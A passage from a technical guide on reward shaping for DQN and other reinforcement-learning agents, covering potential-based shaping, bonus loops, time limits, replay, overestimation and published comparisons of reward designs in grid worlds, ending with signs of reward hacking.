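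*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, and it assumes a table of Q-values, which DQN doesn't have. A designer can raise all of a network's outputs by a constant, but giving each state its own starting value requires first training the network on those values, and later updates to one state also change the values of others. The shaping reward is part of every stored step, so its information isn't lost as training continues. Shaping also subtracts the potential from the Q-values, so the network has little to learn if the potential is close to the true values.

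### Choosing where the potential sits

Adding a constant to the potential changes how a new agent behaves, even though it leaves the ranking of states the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives this from the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only when the training reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. The training reward should therefore be above this threshold for moves towards the goal and below it for other moves.

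With Q₀ = 0, the dividing line is a reward of 0. The potential −(steps left)/10 is on the wrong side of it:

| First move tried at the start | Reward with −(steps left)/10 | Reward with 1 − (steps left)/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right move | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Standing still | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong move | 0.01 | −0.09 |

With the first potential, a greedy agent that tries the wrong move first will favour it the next time it is at the start. With the second, the agent stops choosing the wrong move after one attempt and keeps choosing the right one. Every correct move along the route earns a positive reward.

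To add b to every reward except the last, the designer lowers the potential by b / (1 − γ). Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the ordinary task reward per step. For a step cost of 1 and estimates that start at 0, this gives b = 1, which cancels the step cost. They tested several values of b:

| Task | Algorithm | Task reward per step | Shifts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
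| Grid with a reward of 1 at the goal | Q-learning | 0 | Only the recommended one |
| Grid with a step cost | Q-learning | −1 | Only the recommended one, and not in every run |
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole) | DQN | 1 | 0 and below |
| Mountain Car | DQN | −1 | 0 and 1, with 1 the best |

The grid results come from five training runs per setting and the DQN results from ten. In the second grid, training either succeeded quickly or failed completely. With γ = 0.95, setting b = 1 lowers the potential by 20. The potential has to be 0 when an episode ends, so the reward for the last step rose by 20, even when the episode ran out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had stopped.

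In Mountain Car, Müller and Kudenko got better results by cancelling the step penalty, while Sun and colleagues got better results by making the rewards more negative. The potential may explain the difference, since an agent without guidance benefits from trying everything, whereas an agent with a good potential learns faster if it follows the first move that is rewarded. The theory applies to Q-learning's updates, which may be why Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw no improvement when they raised a potential by 1 for PPO.

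### Remembering which bonuses the agent has had

A one-time bonus makes the reward depend on the past. Suppose the agent in the example grid earns 0.5 for its first pickup of the key and nothing for later ones. Consider two histories:

- The agent has walked up to the key for the first time.
- The agent has picked the key up, earned the bonus and put the key back in the same place.

The grid looks identical in both cases, so the network gives the pickup a single Q-value. The correct values are 0.5 + 0.531 = 1.031 for the first history and 0.531 for the second. If half the pickups in the replay buffer are first pickups, the network learns the average, 0.781.

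Once the agent holds the key, walking on to the goal is worth 0.590. Dropping the key leads to a state that the network values at 0.781, so dropping it is worth 0.9 × 0.781 ≈ 0.703. The greedy agent therefore drops the key and picks it up again, for no reward. The network has in effect learned a repeatable bonus of 0.25, twice the safe size. As useless pickups fill the buffer, the average reward for a pickup falls, and the agent may go back to walking to the goal. But then most pickups are first pickups again, and the error can return.

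Adding an input that records whether the agent has already received the bonus fixes this problem. Giving the network the last four frames, as is usual for Atari agents, helps only if the agent picked up the key very recently. A potential that depends on whether the agent holds the key needs no extra input, because the agent's inventory is already part of the state.

*Reward machines*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, apply this remedy to any reward that depends on a sequence of events. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages. Certain events move it from one stage to another, and each move pays a reward. For the key it needs three stages:

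| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus unpaid | Agent picks up the key | Bonus paid | 0.5 |
| Bonus unpaid | Agent reaches the goal | Finished | 1 |
| Bonus paid | Agent picks up the key | Bonus paid | 0 |
| Bonus paid | Agent reaches the goal | Finished | 1 |

The network receives the current stage along with the grid, so it can learn 1.031 and 0.531 separately. The program also has the machine's rules, so it can take one real pickup and compute the reward it would have earned at each stage. This gives the network extra training examples without more steps in the environment. However, the number of stages can grow quickly. Five one-time bonuses need six stages before the goal if their order is fixed, and 32 if they can be collected in any order.

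### Time limits that look like endings

When an episode ends, DQN's target contains no next-state value, so a program that treats a time limit as an ending trains the agent as if no further reward were available. If the agent steps onto the square next to the goal just as time runs out, the target is 0 instead of 0.9. If a fifth of the stored steps onto that square end this way, the estimate settles at 0.72.

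With a step penalty, the error is reversed, and places where the agent tends to run out of time look better than they are. If the penalty is 0.05 per step, wandering for ever has a value of −0.5, but the target for a step on which time runs out is only −0.05.

Environments now commonly report the two cases separately, as "terminated" and "truncated". One of the Atari tools in Stable-Baselines3 combines them into a single "done" signal to decide when to stop repeating an action. This is harmless there, and the tool still passes on both signals, but a designer who used the combined signal to compute DQN's targets would make the error above. The library can also report a lost life as an ending, which acts like a penalty equal to all the reward the agent could still have earned.

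If the task really is to reach the goal within 100 steps, running out of time is a true ending. The network then needs the remaining time as an input, or it will again give the same estimate for situations with different values.

The right potential at the time limit depends on whether the DQN target includes the next state's value. If it doesn't, the potential should be 0, as in Grześ's rule. If it does, the next state should keep its ordinary potential. For the step onto the square next to the goal, the correct shaped value is 1.10, but setting the potential to 0 while still adding the next state's value gives 1.19.

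Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potential left over at a time limit doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach the goal in time. In a grid with eight rooms, Q-learning with uncorrected shaping also did better than a more resource-intensive method designed to remove the error. But the theorem doesn't compare those policies with ones that run out of time, such as waiting with the key.

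### Rare events in the replay buffer

DQN learns only from the steps it draws from its buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 50,000 steps, one of them the agent's only arrival at the goal, and each update uses 32 random steps. DQN draws the arrival about once every 1,560 updates. If it updates once for every four steps the agent takes, it draws the arrival about eight times before newer experience replaces it. A larger buffer would keep the arrival longer, but DQN would draw it less often, so the total would still be about eight.

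If the same agent picks up the key in half of its 100-step episodes, the buffer contains 250 pickups and the network trains on one about every six updates. The network can therefore learn the bonus thoroughly when it has barely begun to learn about the goal.

*Prioritised replay*, which Pohlen and colleagues used, samples a step more often when the network's error on it is larger. If the error is 1 for the arrival at the goal and 0.01 for every other step, the arrival is sampled about once in 16 updates.

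Rewards that are both rare and very large cause a separate problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to output numbers up to 1,023, but gave it a target of 65,535 once in every 1,000 examples. To handle the large target, ordinary training needed a learning rate so low that the network hardly improved on the other examples, while Pop-Art did much better. The size of rewards therefore matters when following the advice to make the goal worth far more than the bonuses. Zhai and colleagues' DQN agents could handle rewards of 1,000 at the goal and 2 per bonus in a small grid, but the original Atari clipping would have reduced both to 1.

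If a designer changes a bonus or a potential during training, steps already in the buffer still carry the old amounts. Sun and colleagues avoid this by storing the original reward and applying their shifts when they draw a step.

### Overestimation

The max in DQN's target picks the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance. Suppose all seven MiniGrid actions are equally good in some state, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The chance that all seven are too low is 1 in 128, so the maximum is too high by 0.098 on average. If the same thing happens in every state and the episode never ends, the errors accumulate to 0.9 × 0.098 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.89, almost the value of the goal.

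The target for the step onto the goal contains no next state, so it is not overestimated in this way. Overestimation should therefore favour behaviour that keeps the episode going, such as collecting a repeatable bonus, even when the bonus is small enough to be safe in theory. This is a reason to keep the bonus well below the thresholds.

Double DQN reduces overestimation by using the current network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value. If one network overestimates an action by chance, the other is less likely to overestimate it too. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary DQN overestimated its returns in all 57 Atari games they tested. They added a final layer that raises or lowers the estimates for all actions in a state together, which reduced overestimation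 in every game and improved overall scores.

They also cite a Double DQN agent for the game Seaquest whose Q-values averaged 15, with the best action only 0.04 ahead of the second best. An error of 0.3% could change its choice. Rewards that don't depend on the agent's actions make this worse. In a task that never ends, a reward of 0.15 on every step with γ = 0.99 adds 15 to every Q-value without changing the differences between actions.

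### How far ahead the agent looks

The discount factor decides whether a distant goal can compete with a nearby bonus:

| γ | Present value of a reward of 1 in 100 steps | Delay after which it is worth less than 0.05 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 29 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 299 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 2,995 steps |

In the Atari game Time Pilot, van Hasselt and colleagues' unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at everything else and scored more in the long run. Both used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which covers only a dozen or so seconds of play. The unclipped agent received more accurate rewards, but with this discount factor it gave little weight to the points it would later lose by advancing so fast.

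A higher γ lowers the safe size of repeatable bonuses and makes the Q-values harder to learn. With γ = 0.999, moving one step closer to the goal raises the value by only 0.1%. When DQN raises its estimate for one state, the estimate for the similar state after it tends to rise too. This raises the next target, so the estimates can keep pushing each other up. Pohlen and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999 by penalising updates that changed the next state's estimate. Their agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, although it also learned from recordings of an expert player.

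## Comparing reward designs in a grid world

A designer can work out on paper which behaviour a reward favours, but only training shows whether a given agent learns that behaviour in the time available. Training results can still mislead, because a reward that does best with one discount factor or algorithm may be among the worst with another, and a few lucky runs can make a poor reward look good.

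### Setting up the comparison

The groups of agents should differ only in their reward. The network, learning rate, discount factor, exploration and number of training steps should be the same. Training all agents for the same number of episodes instead would favour bad rewards, because agents that take longer to reach the goal would get more experience. With a limit of 100 steps per episode, 1,000 episodes give 100,000 steps to an agent that always runs out of time, but only 10,000 to an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps.

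The designer should judge all the agents by the same measure of task success. Molinghen and Lenaerts, for example, compared their laser-grid teams by how often the agents reached an exit, regardless of any bonuses earned on the way. Training returns aren't comparable across designs because each design gives different rewards. In the example grid, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever for a bonus of 0.15 has a higher training return than one that goes straight to the goal without a bonus.

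Training runs often succeed or fail almost completely. If a reward works in 60% of runs, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time and all fail 6% of the time. Even with ten runs, the measured success rate is typically off by about 15 percentage points. A designer who tries many rewards and keeps the best should retrain with new seeds before reporting a score, because the best score was probably partly luck.

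Random exploration can hide a fault in the greedy policy. An agent whose greedy policy turns left and right forever will soon break out of the loop if one action in ten is random, and it may then reach the goal. The designer should therefore test the greedy policy on layouts the agent hasn't trained on. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports how many of 2,048 agents per setting reached the goal within 200 steps in greedy tests on Mountain Car.

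It also matters how the agents fail. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the agents with the fewest early deaths never learned to reach the goal. Each way of ending a test episode points to a different fault in the reward:

| Result of the test episode | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Goal reached, but late | A bonus off the shortest route, or a reward for every step |
| Death | A step cost that is too large, or a hazard penalty that is too small |
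| Time runs out in a loop | A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly |
| Time runs out while standing still | A heavy penalty on a risk the agent has to take |
| Time runs out while exploring | Too little guidance or too little training |

A program can detect loops exactly if actions always have the same effect and the agent's choice depends only on the current situation. Once the agent's position and direction and the states of the key and door all match an earlier step in the episode, the agent will repeat the same actions until time runs out.

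### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

The most thorough comparison of rewards across algorithms uses a grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto designed for *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), a study of the origin of animals' rewards. They distinguished fitness, which evolution selects for, from the reward an animal learns from. Fitness serves as the task measure here.

The grid is 6×6, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Drinking is therefore a sub-goal that the agent has to meet repeatedly.

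Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each with one value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They trained agents with Q-learning and γ = 0.99 for a single life of 75,000 steps. The best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither.

The gap of 0.04 between the first two numbers acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had such a penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. With some other rewards, the agents were thirsty far less often but didn't eat enough. Agents that received a positive reward for being fed and 0 otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspected that these agents explored too little because, without negative rewards, their initial estimates near 0 were not optimistic.

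In a second grid, the food was in boxes and appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 in most other situations. With this reward, agents learned to open boxes before there was anything to eat, and began eating regularly as soon as food appeared.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Hungry-Thirsty grid to episodes of 200 steps and measures performance by the number of steps on which the agent is fed. The task reward is 1 on each of those steps and 0 on the others. This is written as [0, 0, 1, 1] for the states hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

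Small changes to the four numbers can make the agent stop eating. One person in their study chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. If drinking on every step keeps thirst away, an agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 per step. The alternative is to walk to the food, turn back if thirst comes on the way, and otherwise eat until it does, which takes ten meals on average. Which behaviour earns more depends on the distance:

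| Steps from water to food | Share of steps fed when going back and forth | Reward per step, going back and forth | Reward per step, staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Booth and colleagues also computed the best policies and found that this reward works when food and water are close together and fails when they are in opposite corners. These are the shortest and longest distances in a 4×4 version of the grid. A designer who tested the reward only with food and water close together would have missed the failure.

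### 5,196 rewards with Q-learning

Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions, leaving out some that plainly favoured drinking over eating. They trained ten Q-learning agents for each combination of reward function and setting, with 2,000 episodes per agent. They counted the steps on which the agents were fed during all of training, so an agent that learns the right behaviour late gets a low score.

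They then retrained the rewards whose scores had changed most between settings, this time with 1,000 agents each. Divided by the number of episodes, the results include:

| Reward | Fed steps per episode | Fed steps after changing one setting |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 49.6 with γ = 0.99 | 5.0 with γ = 0.5 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 47.1 with γ = 0.8 | 6.3 with γ = 0.99 |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 38.9 with α = 0.05 | 13.8 with α = 0.25 |

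In the top row, changing γ changes which behaviour is best. A hungry agent loses 0.1 in reward per step after a drink, but only 0.05 while thirsty. With γ = 0.5 and food five steps away, drinking reduces the agent's discounted reward by about 0.09 and leads to meals that add about 0.01, so the agent does best never to drink.

The second row probably reflects slow learning, as with large step penalties. Estimates that start near 0 may have to fall to −100 with γ = 0.99, but only to −5 with γ = 0.8. Until they do, the agent keeps trying actions that don't help.

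To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This number is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Settings compared, all with Q-learning | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
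| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two settings put 53.5% of the pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each score comes from only ten agents, food and water were in randomly chosen corners, and many of the rewards may be about equally good. Booth and colleagues don't report how well two rankings from the same setting agree, which would show how much noise contributes.

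The top of the ranking changed less than these numbers suggest. The best reward with γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In the tests with 1,000 agents, it gave 49 fed steps per episode with γ = 0.99, 54 with γ = 0.8 and 50 with γ = 0.5. At each of the two lower discount factors, it did at least as well as the reward that had ranked first in the tests with ten agents. It ignores thirst and equals 0.55 times the task reward, minus 0.05, so it has the same best policy as the task reward when every episode has the same length. Its results still depended on the learning rate. With α = 0.25, it gave only 27 fed steps per episode, while the best reward for that setting gave 38.

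### The same rewards with four algorithms

Training neural networks took too long to repeat this with thousands of rewards. Booth and colleagues therefore took 107 rewards that people had written during their study, all of which favour the right behaviour in easy layouts. They trained agents on each for 5,000 episodes, with ten runs for each of Q-learning, double DQN, PPO and A2C:

| Algorithms compared | Kendall's τ |
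|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and double DQN | −0.01 |
| PPO and double DQN | −0.04 |
| Double DQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

Only PPO and A2C, which both adjust the policy directly, gave clearly related rankings. With 107 rewards, chance can move τ by about 0.13 in either direction, so the other pairs of rankings could still be weakly related. The lack of a clear relationship is most surprising for double DQN and Q-learning, because both learn Q-values from nearly the same update. Tuning a reward on a table of Q-values is therefore a poor way to find one that suits a network.

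With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], double DQN agents had 46 fed steps per episode and A2C agents had almost none. When Booth and colleagues repeated this with 30 new runs, double DQN agents had 28 and A2C agents had 3. The difference was still large, but the first figures had exaggerated it, as usually happens when someone picks out the most extreme of many results.

The scale of the rewards can matter as much as their order. The reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is again the task reward, rescaled and with a constant subtracted. With it, Q-learning agents were fed on about 60 steps per episode and A2C agents on about 12. For A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the unmodified task reward, [0, 0, 1, 1].

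Each of the four algorithms used one fixed set of hyperparameters, so the results may not hold for other settings. A2C, for example, might have handled the larger rewards better with a different learning rate. This is another reason to test a reward with the algorithm and settings that will be used, and to test it again if either changes.

### What 30 experts wrote

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to train an agent for the Hungry-Thirsty grid. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. During training they could watch the task measure, the return from their own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

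To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, so slow learning played no part. They computed the best policy for each person's reward and discount factor, and compared how often it ate with the best policy for the task reward:

| Grid | Rewards that work with food and water closest | Rewards that work with food and water farthest apart |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
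| 4×4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The other 53% wrote rewards that did not encode the task. An agent that learned such a reward perfectly would have eaten less than it could in at least some layouts. Nearly everyone (97%) added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone.

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% of them chose rewards by rating how good each situation was. One gave 1 to the best situation, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. This person considered thirst worse than hunger, so gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink. With food nine steps away, drinking earns 0.3 per step, while going back and forth between food and water earns about −0.08.

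In effect, these participants treated value as reward. A hungry agent that has just drunk is in a better position than a thirsty one, but the algorithm adds up the rewards from every step. Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them saw that an agent could collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but that person's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], fails in this way.

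Many participants also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained every reward each person had tried, using double DQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. Of 22 people, 15 (68%) had tried a reward that beat their final choice by at least four fed steps per episode with at least one of the algorithms. That condition is easy to meet, because a final choice that works well with one algorithm might still be beaten with another. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24 people (46%).

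In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. To judge that reward, 18 had watched the trained agent and 15 had plotted a performance measure, but only 6 had plotted the return from the reward they were changing. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the problem and another to help the algorithm learn, and treating the second as one of the algorithm's settings.

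### Ranking behaviours before training

A designer can catch some of these mistakes without training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses Kendall's τ to compare a person's ranking of several possible behaviours with a ranking of the same behaviours by their returns. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the result, provided that all the behaviours start from the same distribution of states.

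In the example grid, a person would rank the direct route first, a route with a two-step detour before the key second, and picking up and dropping the key for ever last. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus for every pickup, the returns and the agreement are:

| Bonus per pickup | Direct route | Route with detour | Key for ever | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.192 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.373 | 0.384 | 0.33 |
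| 0.15 | 0.497 | 0.402 | 0.576 | −0.33 |

With a bonus of 0.10, the direct route is still best, but the agreement has already dropped because the endless loop now scores higher than a slightly slow success. An agent that hasn't yet found the direct route could easily settle for the loop. The method can only catch behaviours that someone thinks to list.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 practitioners who chose between rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty grid. With the measure, they were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that produced good policies than when they saw only the rewards, and 82% preferred having it. The group is small, and choosing from a list is easier than writing a reward from scratch.

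### Shaping on nine MiniGrid tasks

Wang and colleagues held the algorithm fixed and varied the task. They trained PPO agents on nine MiniGrid tasks for 3,000 episodes, with ten seeds per condition. Some agents received only the task reward and others a hand-written shaping reward with tuned bonuses. For a third group, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward in one attempt. For a fourth, the model could revise its reward up to three times after seeing the results of 500-episode trial runs. The table gives the share of successes in the last 100 training episodes:

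| Task | No shaping | Machine-written | Machine-written and refined | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
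| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

In the 8×8 version of DoorKey, PPO almost never solved the task with the task reward alone, but always did when it also received bonuses for intermediate steps. In the 5×5 version, agents found the goal without these bonuses, so even good ones didn't help, and some of the machine-written rewards made results worse.

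On FourRooms, where the agent only has to find the goal and there is no key or door to reward on the way, no shaping gave the best average. Its lead over the hand-made reward is much larger than variation between seeds would explain, but its lead over the refined reward is not. On LavaGap, the results for no shaping and hand-made shaping were too close to tell apart. Shaping did little on the two hardest tasks, where every group stayed below 1%.

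Wang and colleagues also tried a bonus for unfamiliar situations. On DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded about 15% of the time when the bonus was multiplied by 0.1, and 100% of the time when it was multiplied by 0.01. Agents did not solve DoorKey-8×8 with any of the bonus sizes tested.

Machine-written rewards averaged 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8, but few runs scored near that average. The standard deviation was 47 points, close to the largest possible, because most of the rewards led to either almost complete success or almost complete failure. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of these rewards, using the same five seeds for each. They attributed 96% of the variation to the choice of reward, although with so few rewards the true share could be as low as 66%. Ten more runs with one machine-written reward would therefore be of little use in predicting how well another will work.

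In one example of this refinement, the first version of the reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key. With γ = 0.99, holding the key forever is worth as much as reaching the goal. In the trial run, 29% of episodes succeeded. The language model then removed the bonus for holding the key and rewarded the agent for getting farther across the grid than before, which raised success to 67%. After further changes to the bonuses, success reached 99% in full training.

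### A warning rule and its false alarms

After each trial run, a program checked whether the mean training reward was above 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded. If so, it sent the language model a warning that the agent might be collecting shaping rewards without doing the task. This check takes little computation and catches agents such as the one that walked in circles for forward-step rewards.

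The rule can also flag a reward that is working. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 each for fetching the key and opening the door, and has learned to do both but has found the goal in only 10% of episodes. Its mean reward is above 1 and its success rate is below 20%, so the rule flags the reward even though the agent has learned most of the task. The language model may then remove the bonuses that helped the agent learn those steps.

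Wang and colleagues suspected such false alarms when success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% after they switched the rule off. But each figure comes from only three seeds. In the same experiment, success fell from 71% to 18% after they switched off another rule, which could never have fired because it needed trial runs of more than 1,000 episodes. Since the result can change by 53 points when an inactive rule is removed, the 29-point rise is weak evidence of false alarms.

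The rule clearly gave false alarms on simulated walking robots. These tasks have no success signal, so the program recorded 0% success, and the ordinary reward was around 2,000. The rule fired every time, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. On the one-legged Hopper robot, agents trained with the refined rewards averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained equally long without shaping.

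The rule also misses agents that put off reaching the goal to collect bonuses, because their success rate stays high.

### How much the refinement itself contributed

The refined rewards had three advantages over those written in one attempt. The language model received a list of common mistakes, it saw results from the trial runs, and it had several chances. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these on two tasks:

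| How the language model's reward came about | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, 4,500 training episodes instead of 3,000 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revisions based on success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full refinement, with specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

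Longer training doesn't explain the result on DoorKey-8×8, where agents without any shaping still succeeded only 4.7% of the time after 4,500 episodes. Trying several rewards helps if the program keeps the best one. The list of common mistakes accounts for much of the remaining improvement. The specific warnings may also help, but the differences between the last two rows are within the noise, as are those between full refinement and the best of three.

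A stricter test gave every language model a full description of MiniGrid and the same advice from the beginning. Each pair of runs started from the same reward and differed only in whether the model could revise it:

| Language model | Task | One attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
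| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Better instructions alone improved Haiku's first attempts by about 21 points on both tasks. A simpler search, which generated two rewards and revised the better one twice, had higher averages than Haiku's refinement on both tasks with the same number of calls and training episodes, but these differences could again be due to chance.

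The 86.7% figure for KeyCorridor is particularly uncertain, because a repeat with five seeds gave 55.2%. None of this weakens the comparison between no shaping and hand-made shaping on DoorKey-8×8, because neither used the language model.

### What the two studies show together

Both studies found that the choice of reward can decide whether the same algorithm succeeds or fails, and that shaping can make a good result worse. With PPO, the plain task reward had the highest average in the Hungry-Thirsty grid, on FourRooms and on LavaGap, but it was nearly useless on DoorKey-8×8. The difference plausibly depends on how soon an agent gets the task reward by chance. A hungry agent may eat many times in its first episodes and is rewarded for each meal, while an agent in DoorKey gets no task reward until it reaches the goal.

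The scores can't be compared because Booth and colleagues added up success over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, while Wang and colleagues measured only the last 100 episodes. Hungry-Thirsty episodes always last 200 steps, so no agent can gain by ending one early or delaying its end. Unlike the MiniGrid rewards, the four-number rewards can't express a one-time bonus. Neither study took its main scores from greedy policies on new layouts, so exploration may have concealed loops in some agents' behavior.

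The MiniGrid results can't be assumed to carry over to DQN either. Wang and colleagues used only PPO and warn that some of the failures may come from how PPO learns. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, the rankings for PPO and double DQN were unrelated. The bonuses that worked on DoorKey-8×8 are a sensible starting point for a DQN agent, but they need to be tested with DQN.

### Recent comparisons with DQN

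There are fewer published tests of DQN with several rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) trained DQN on the opening level of the game. With a reward of 100 for finishing, −50 for dying and 0.5 per step for moving in the right direction, the agent succeeded in 10.6% of attempts. With another version that also gave 3 for question blocks, it succeeded in 93.4%.

The paper attributes the difference to the replay buffer. Wins were rare under the first reward, so the buffer filled with deaths. Question blocks are spread over the level and an agent acting at random hits them often, so the bonus for hitting them gave the network more varied rewards to learn from. A player can finish the level without touching a question block, so a bonus can help DQN even when it rewards an unnecessary step. Simpler methods that keep their estimates in a table did as well as DQN on the level.

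The reward can also affect whether another part of the training helps. *Stochastic Resetting* studies whether returning an agent to its starting position at random moments helps it learn. In a version of Mountain Car with a longer valley, resets sped up learning when only the goal earned a reward. When every step earned −1, resets made little difference, and very frequent ones were slightly harmful.

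*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) compared four schedules for DQN in a grid world: only a reward at the goal, only frequent rewards, and a switch from either one to the other during training. Only the switch from the goal reward to potential-based shaping made the network's loss smoother, with shallower local minima. A smoother loss may make training easier, but a designer would still have to count how often each agent reaches the goal to compare how well they do the task.

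## Finding and repairing unintended behaviour

Published comparisons can help a designer choose a reward, but the designer still has to check how the trained agent behaves. The easiest checks use numbers that a training program can log anyway. Repairing a fault is harder, because a change that removes one unwanted behaviour may leave others in place.

### Signs of trouble

Suppose the designer of the example grid pays 0.15 for every pickup of the key and stops each episode after 100 steps. This bonus is just large enough to make picking up and dropping the key for ever the best behaviour. The log would show the difference in several places:

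| Logged for each episode | Straight to the goal | Picking up and dropping the key |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, undiscounted | 1.15 | 7.35 |
| Goal reached | Yes | No |
| Different situations visited | 11 | 5 |
| Length | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Share of the reward from the key bonus | 13% | 100% |

**Training reward that rises while the task measure stays flat** is the easiest sign to check. Every few thousand steps, the training program should run perhaps 100 test episodes with the greedy policy and plot the success rate next to the training reward. It should also record the number of steps per success, to catch agents that delay finishing. The pattern can be harmless early in training, as with the suspected false alarms in Wang and colleagues' MiniGrid experiments. More elaborate detectors also make mistakes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*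 (Shihab, 2025) reports 78.4% precision across 15 environments, which means about one alarm in five was false.

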